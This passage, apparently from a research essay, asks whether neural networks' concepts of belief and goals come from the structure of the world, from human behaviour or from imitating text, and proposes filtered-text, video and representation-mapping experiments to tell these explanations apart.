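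Studies of deaf children also link language to understanding false beliefs. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn a sign language late. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that these late learners are slow to understand false beliefs, even when the tests use as little language as possible. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" predict their success. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) base the conclusion in their title, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, on work that included 35 deaf young people in Peru.

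The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* stresses that people can fail a false-belief test and still have some idea of other minds. According to *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, first-group signers easily took on the perspectives of several characters when telling a story, as many as second-group signers did. The homesigners also managed a game where they had to bet on which sticker someone else would like.

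Tracking goals seems to require little or no language, since 3-month-olds and apes do it. People apparently need more help to reliably predict what someone with a false belief will do, and language is one source of that help. If so, a language model that learns the concept of false belief from sentences containing "thinks" may be learning it partly as children do.

But the Nicaraguan case also counts against the idea that people have the concept only because they copy it from existing language. The first group had no established language to learn from, and within a generation their successors were using many more mental-state verbs. Hearing Nicaraguans had such words and may have influenced them. Even so, it looks as if a community whose members have to predict and talk about one another will soon develop words for belief, which supports the human-behaviour explanation.

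### Shared ancestry and human-made tests

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly 7 or 8 million years ago. If that ancestor already tracked goals, humans, chimpanzees and bonobos may all have inherited the ability from it. Their agreement would then count as one observation instead of three, much like the agreement of language models with overlapping training text. Evidence from infants is even less independent, because infants have human brains and adults care for them and talk to them from birth. Many of the apes in these experiments had also spent years with human keepers, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn how people in particular behave.

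Ravens are the best candidates for independent evidence. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, so ravens' sensitivity to what a rival can see probably evolved separately from ours. But it evolved in response to a similar problem, since ravens and chimpanzees both compete for food with neighbours that can see and remember. This suggests that tracking what others have seen is useful well beyond primates, but not that it would help with agents of every kind. The raven evidence also concerns knowledge, whereas the dispute is mainly about belief.

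Evidence from animals also does little to test the imitation explanation, which already accepts that people had these concepts before language models did. A chimpanzee that tracks false beliefs would show that a mind can do so without language, but a language model might still have copied its concept from text.

People also designed all of these tests and decided which responses would count. They chose scenes in which belief makes a difference, just as they chose the labels for the probes in language models, and then looked for the pattern they expected from their own concept of belief. An animal that predicted its neighbours well by some other means could fail them all, and researchers would probably record that it didn't understand other minds.

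## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers can choose what a new network learns from, but they can't change what a raven inherited or what an existing language model has read. The table lists six possible training sources, roughly in order of how much human influence each removes. It applies when the agents in the data have lasting goals and are sometimes mistaken, and when the network learns to predict them well.

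| Training source | World structure | Human behaviour | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text without mental-state words | agency concepts | agency concepts | weak or missing |
| Raw video of people | agency concepts | agency concepts | no reason to expect them |
| Recordings of animals | agency concepts | only for animals that act like people | no reason to expect them |
| Artificial agents that people designed | agency concepts | only if the designers copied people | no reason to expect them |
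| Agents that evolved in an open-ended simulation | agency concepts | no reason to expect them | no reason to expect them |
| Data without agents | none | none | none |

Models trained on filtered text or video of people can provide evidence against imitation, but only models trained on data from animals or artificial agents can separate the effect of world structure from that of human behaviour. Data without agents serve as a control, because a probe that finds "belief" in a network trained only on such data is detecting something else.

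### Taking the words out of text

Linguists already have a method for this, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls filtered corpus training. Researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on a full collection of text and one on a copy without any sentence that contains a certain construction. They might remove every sentence like "The keys on the table are old", where the verb must agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "table". If the second model still chooses the right verb in such sentences, it must have learned the rule from other evidence.

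The filters so far have been narrow. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed 0.22% of the sentences in a 100-million-word collection to test one kind of question, and 0.067% to test words such as "herself". "Know", "think" and "want" are among the most common verbs in English, so a filter for mental-state words would remove far more, including much of the fiction. The comparison model should therefore be trained on text with the same number of sentences removed, similar in length and style but chosen without regard to those words.

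No published study seems to have trained a model on text with mentions of belief and intention filtered out. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes a related experiment, testing which kinds of training text improve a model's reasoning about minds. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses a similar idea about consciousness, which Sam Altman of OpenAI attributes to his former colleague Ilya Sutskever. A model would be trained on text that never mentions consciousness, to see whether anything like it appears. The paper suggests using WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, but an encyclopedia contains many sentences about what people believed and wanted, so the text would still need to be filtered.

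Even a thorough filter leaves clues about what people think. "She looked in the box and gasped" contains no verb of thinking, yet it implies that she expected something else. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises this problem for filtering in general. In one study it reviews, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", and their models still learned the pattern from related phrases. In another, researchers inserted invented words into the training text, and the models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Models trained on filtered text may therefore succeed because of evidence that the filter missed.

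Researchers could also train a series of models on text with 50%, 90% and 99% of the mental-state sentences removed. If the concept of belief comes from those sentences, it should weaken steadily as more of them are removed. Researchers could then use a handful of examples to teach each model an invented verb that means "thinks". A model that already had the concept should learn this verb faster than a verb with an equally complicated but useless meaning.

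The scale of training needed is a practical obstacle. *Under the Influence* filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens and describes itself as the largest study of its kind, but the smallest OLMo 2 model was still at chance on David's wine after about 4 trillion tokens. A small model would fail with or without the verbs, so a filtered model's failure is informative only if the same model trained on unfiltered text succeeds. Researchers also cannot save money by filtering only the last stages of training, because Rivière and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" did not change during the training after the initial phase.

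### Video without words

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a plausible starting point for the video test, a network that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. Its developers connected it to a language model only afterwards, so researchers could examine the network before that step. Internet video contains text in captions and signs, so a strict test would have to exclude those frames.

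Such a network can't answer questions, but it can be surprised in a measurable way. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measures surprise as the distance between the network's prediction for the next frames and its encoding of the frames that follow. The study borrowed this idea from experiments on infants' looking times and applied it to objects. For Sally, let S be the surprise when she walks to a given container. The quantity of interest is

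[S(basket) − S(box)] when she missed the move − [S(basket) − S(box)] when she watched it

A network that tracks only the marble would score about zero, and one that tracks what she saw should have a positive score.

A zero could also mean that the network had lost track of the marble. *The Flip Test* (2026) reports that video world models fail to learn the state of the world, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough even for physics. Researchers should check that a network remembers hidden objects before testing it on beliefs. A positive score could also mislead, because a network could predict Sally's path from her posture if she leans towards the box before she sets off. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) found that simple information about body position can support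 much of people's judgement of social scenes.

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven programs that generate video from a picture and a written prompt. The prompts described what a person perceived, believed or wanted, without naming any action. An AI judge then decided whether the person in each video did what someone in that state of mind would do. The programs succeeded on 11.9 to 59.5% of the 744 prompts. They often showed people acting on where things really were rather than where those people believed them to be, the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake with the coloured triangles.

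Some of the benchmark's other figures are hard to reconcile. Wan2.6 reportedly got both prompts right in 51.1% of matched pairs but got only 39.0% of all prompts right, which is possible only if the pairs come from a subset of the prompts. More importantly, the prompts state the belief in words, so the benchmark doesn't test what a network can learn without text.

Wordless animations would be better test material. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) covers goals and preferences, and *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) has scenes of simple shapes that seem to help or hinder one another. In that study, a model that simulates physics and assumes agents are rational matched people's judgements better than did networks that map images directly to answers. Its designers had supplied the concept of a rational agent, as had the designers of earlier models of this kind.

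### Animals, evolved agents and data without agents

Research has barely begun to move from people to animals. *MICE* (2026) is a network trained on the body positions of mice in six datasets, with one to four animals at a time. One part encodes each mouse separately, and a second part combines these encodings. Probes distinguished the animals' behaviours better after the second part than before it. But behaviours such as aggression and courtship are visible in the movements themselves, so a test of agency concepts needs animals that move alike for different reasons. Recordings of ravens hiding food would suit this test well if a rival could see some of the hiding places but not others.

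Networks trained on artificial agents have produced the best text-free evidence so far, from the gridworld observer of Rabinowitz and colleagues to the paired automata of Ehrlich and colleagues, but people designed those agents. An open-ended simulation could reduce this human influence, because its programs reproduce with random changes and compete without a target set by people. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents its simulation as open-ended, but language models control the agents, which brings human text back in. The agents even leave written artefacts for one another. *Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions* (2024) avoids text by evolving small networks that steer a swarm, but it selects them with a fixed measure of fitness.

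The most extreme sources contain no agents at all. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change state according to simple rules. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a transformer trained first on the patterns these automata produce and then on language did better than one trained on ordinary web text in the first stage. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) also tests music, protein sequences and artificial grammars. Humans make music, and the grammars came from annotated English text, so proteins and automata are cleaner controls.

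Given these results, if a network that learns first from artificial agents and then from text does well on false-belief tests, the benefit may be one that any richly structured data would provide. Training an otherwise identical network on cellular automata instead of agents before the text would show whether this is so. Researchers should also test the network before it trains on text, because *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that networks progressively lose what they learned from artificial data once training on language begins.

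### Mapping one network onto another

Finding a belief probe that works on a video network would not show that the network's concept of belief matches a language model's. To test that, researchers need a map between the two models' representations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a map can work, though in a setting with no other agents to predict.

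In each of their world models, an encoder turns an image into numbers, and a six-layer predictor uses those numbers and a planned action to predict the numbers for the next image. The researchers kept ready-made encoders fixed and trained a separate predictor for each. They then measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between each predictor's activity and that of a reference predictor, which used the DINOv2 encoder. During training, overlap rose for the predictors that used two other transformer encoders, SigLIP and MAE, but stayed low for the one that used ResNet, which is not a transformer.

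The encoders already resembled one another, so the predictors might have inherited their similarity. The researchers checked this by tracking the overlap from the encoders into the predictors. The overlap usually fell at the start of training and then often rose again, while the predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders. This makes simple inheritance unlikely, but the overlap didn't rise steadily with longer training.

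They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They then trained only the small adapters that translated between the two parts. The table gives the share of planning tasks that the joined models completed in two environments.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
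| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On the wall task, the complete DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE models had succeeded 90%, 86% and 56% of the time. The researchers attribute the last two failures to MAE's weaker performance there, but this can't fully explain them. MAE's early layers held enough information for its own later layers to succeed in more than half of the attempts, so either the adapter couldn't translate this information or the other models couldn't use it.

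The summary score also overstates how well the joined models perform, because it divides their success rate by the product of the two original models' success rates. SigLIP joined to MAE scores 0.50/(0.86 × 0.56), or about 1.04, although the joined model succeeded less often than either model alone.

Some limits matter more when the question is about beliefs. All the predictors had the same basic design and learned from the same five simulated tasks. SigLIP's encoder had learned from captioned pictures, so human text had already influenced it. An adapter trained on the test task could also learn part of that task.

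### A test of belief and goal directions

A stricter test could work as follows. Researchers train a text model on ordinary text and a video model on silent animations of agents that evolved in a simulation. No part of the video model has ever learned from captions. They prepare every test scene both as an animation and as a plain description of positions and movements, without mental-state words. Then:

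1. They fit a linear map W from the video model's activity to the text model's, using 20,000 scenes without agents, in which objects roll, fall, block one another and disappear behind walls. They test the map on another 2,000.
2. They create 500 scenes with an agent that prefers one of two objects. An earlier clip shows which object it prefers, and a later one shows whether it saw the objects trade places. Each scene has eight versions, which combine two preferences, two actual arrangements and two beliefs about the arrangement.
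3. On 300 of these scenes, they find the video model's belief direction d by subtracting its average activity for one belief from its average activity for the other. They find a goal direction in the same way.
4. They carry each direction over to the text model by computing Wd. Without any further fitting, they check whether it distinguishes beliefs or goals in the text model's activity on the remaining 200 scenes.
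5. They shift the text model's activity along Wd and record where it now predicts the agent will go.

The design with two preferences makes the intervention test hard to pass by accident. An agent that wants the marble and thinks it is on the left goes left, and so does one that wants the cup and thinks the marble is on the right. Changing either the belief or the goal should therefore reverse the predicted movement, and changing both should leave it the same. A direction that only represents "left" would fail, because it would push the prediction the same way whatever the agent wanted. The model's answer about where the marble really is should not change in any of these cases.

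The 200 test scenes are about enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50% with 80% power at the usual 5% level, which takes 194 independent scenes. The eight versions of each scene aren't independent, so they don't count as 1,600 scenes. A claim about the training source also needs several networks of each kind. If five trained video models all did better than five untrained ones, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 252.

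The map has a weakness that could make the whole test fail for an uninteresting reason. If scenes without agents never vary the video model's activity along d, the map has nothing to learn from in that direction. Let P be the projection onto the directions that do vary in those scenes. The share of d that the map covers is

c = ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

If c is close to zero, we learn almost nothing from a failure to carry over. Adding scenes with outdated records, such as a photograph of an object that has since moved, might raise c. But this changes the question slightly, because a success could then mean that both networks represent a belief the way they represent an old photograph. Researchers should fit one map with these scenes and one without.

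The other controls each remove a rival explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained networks of the same design | similarity due to design |
| A video model trained on cellular automata | an effect of any structured data |
| A map fitted to shuffled pairs of scenes | a map flexible enough to match anything |
| 1,000 random directions of the same length | an effect of any disturbance |
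| Scenes where the agent learns of the swap by a signal | a record of what it last saw |
| A probe that receives only positions and postures | visible cues to the next move |

The researchers should publish their criteria before they begin. A reasonable standard for success would require the carried belief direction to reach 60% accuracy, beat 99% of the random directions and change the predicted path at least half as often as the text model's own belief direction does. It should also leave the answer about the marble unchanged in more than 95% of scenes. The researchers should judge the goal direction separately, since goals may carry over even if beliefs don't.

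A failure counts against convergence only if the video model predicts well what mistaken agents will do, the map carries an ordinary property such as the marble's location, and c is at least, say, 0.5. If these conditions hold and the video model's own belief direction works but doesn't carry over, the two models hold the same information in different forms. If no belief direction works in the video model, it predicts mistaken agents in some other way, which would count more heavily against the world-structure explanation.

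Success would show that predicting such agents is enough to produce a concept that matches the text model's. The filtered-text experiment would still be useful, because the text model may have acquired its concept in a different way.

### Agents unlike people

The agents in all these scenes have separate minds and fairly stable aims. Other agents don't, and the boldest version of the world-structure explanation covers them too.

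In a large flock, for example, a few quantities for the whole group may predict more than the aims of its members. Studies of swarms often use a measure of alignment,

ψ = ‖u₁ + … + u_N‖ / N

where each u is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way one member is moving. If all 100 birds fly north, ψ is 1, and if half fly south, it is 0. The study of evolved swarms uses this measure, along with clustering and a quantity like the viscosity of a fluid. *Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories* (2026) looks instead for rules about how members affect one another's movement. People chose these descriptions, so they don't show what a network would learn, but they make it plausible that a predictor trained only on swarms would represent alignment and spacing instead of intentions. Beliefs might return when one bird sees a hawk that the others have missed.

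Agents without stable goals pose the same problem as the walker that sometimes changed goals halfway. Suppose an agent switches between two goals with probability s at each step. The probability that it has the same goal n steps later is

[1 + (1 − 2s)ⁿ] / 2

With s at 0.01, the agent has the same goal ten steps later 91% of the time. With s at 0.1, it does so only 55% of the time, so knowing the present goal hardly helps to predict the later one. A predictor would do better to learn how often the agent switches and what triggers a switch, which is something like the concept of an impulse.

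Agents that share memory would change the concept of belief in another way. If Sally and Anne shared one memory, Sally would know about the move as soon as Anne made it, and a predictor would need one belief for the pair instead of one for each girl. If they exchanged memories only every hour, the predictor would need to track which copy of the memory each girl was using. Belief would still be a useful concept, but it would belong to a copy of the memory more than to an individual. Separate estimates for Sally and Anne would also lose information, because their hidden states would no longer be independent.

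Researchers can check in advance whether a concept of belief is useful for predicting a given kind of agent. They could train two networks of the same size to predict the agents, and give one an extra input that records what each agent has learned. If the extra input doesn't improve predictions, it wouldn't be surprising if the other network didn't develop a concept of belief. If the input improves predictions a lot, and the other network still doesn't develop the concept after ample training, that would be good evidence against the world-structure explanation.

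### Whether the hypothesis can fail

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would probably never accept such a failure. In its example, two systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. If only the first develops a concept of blue, defenders can attribute the difference to the cameras.

The post's other example is a game on a board of 36 black and white squares. A player earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program that has to be short will use the category "top half", but a program with plenty of memory can list what to do for every square. A player that earns points for the rim and the centre will use different categories. The post warns that once defenders make exceptions for differences in senses, surroundings, limits and goals,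 they are close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems share concepts if they are the same in every respect.

Defenders in the comments reject most of these excuses. One replies that finding capable systems with different goals and limits that didn't converge would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. In this commenter's view, having different senses only raises the level of ability required for convergence. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The commenter also predicts that natural concepts form a discrete set. Systems may use different concepts from that set, but they shouldn't vary along a continuum. A system could reason without these concepts, the commenter says, but it would need enormous amounts of computation or data.

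Another commenter puts both players on the same board. To predict an opponent that earns points for the rim, a player now needs the category "rim", even though the rim never affects its own score. This is especially relevant to agency, because one agent's goal becomes part of another agent's surroundings. The commenter also concedes that the category is natural only where such an opponent exists.

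These replies make the hypothesis testable in principle, but a defender could still dismiss any network without a concept of belief as not capable enough. The test above therefore measures prediction separately and sets the required level beforehand. To test the claim about discreteness, researchers could train 50 networks on the same agents with different memory limits and rewards, then compare the variables they use. The commenter's prediction holds if the variables fall into a few clusters, but not if they vary smoothly with the limits and rewards.

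### Data that people chose to record

Another objection is that even text-free data reflects human choices. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, at speeds that suit human vision, and people decide where to point them. Programmers write the rules of every simulation, including open-ended ones. Combining more sources gives a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, so agreement among networks might still come from those choices.

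All data reflect human choices, but some choices matter much more than others. A camera's frame rate contains no information about where Sally thinks her marble is. But if a camera operator turns to the box just before Sally does, the framing reveals the operator's own expectation. Researchers can deal with this problem by varying how they record. They could use fixed cameras that record at random times, and in some runs replace the images with sound or with position signals from tags on people and objects. If networks trained on these different records all develop matching belief directions, no single choice of instrument explains the match. Researchers could vary simulations in the same way by having several teams write the rules independently.

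Experiments can test whether observers that can follow agents' movements, at roughly the scale on which those agents act, tend to develop the concept of belief even when the observers have different instruments and designers. A network that receives data only about molecules or galaxies may have no use for the concept. No experiment can settle whether belief is part of reality apart from every observer, but the narrower claim is the useful one for predicting what an unfamiliar AI will understand, provided the AI has data about agents' movements at that scale.

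### What a result would be worth

Suppose researchers run the mapping test with a video model trained on evolved agents. The probabilities below are invented, on the assumption that half of all attempts fail one of the checks and so produce no result.

| Outcome | World structure | Human behaviour | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The belief direction carries over | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| It fails although every check succeeds | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
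| A check fails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A success would favour world structure over imitation by ten to one (0.40/0.04) and over human behaviour by five to one. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three explanations would then give world structure a probability of 77%. A failure, if every check passed, would favour imitation over world structure by 4.6 to one and lower that person's probability for world structure to about 10%.

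The checks make the negative result informative. Without them, researchers couldn't tell the last two rows apart. A failure would then have a probability of 0.60 under world structure and 0.96 under imitation, a ratio of only 1.6 to one in favour of imitation.

This experiment hardly separates the human behaviour explanation from imitation, so it needs a second version in which the video model learns from recordings of people. Suppose that each result of the second version is as likely under human behaviour as under world structure, that the other probabilities stay the same as in the first version, and that the results of the two versions are independent under each explanation. If the belief direction carried over in the version with people but not in the one with evolved agents, someone who began equally confident in the three explanations would give human behaviour 74%, world structure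 18% and imitation 8%.
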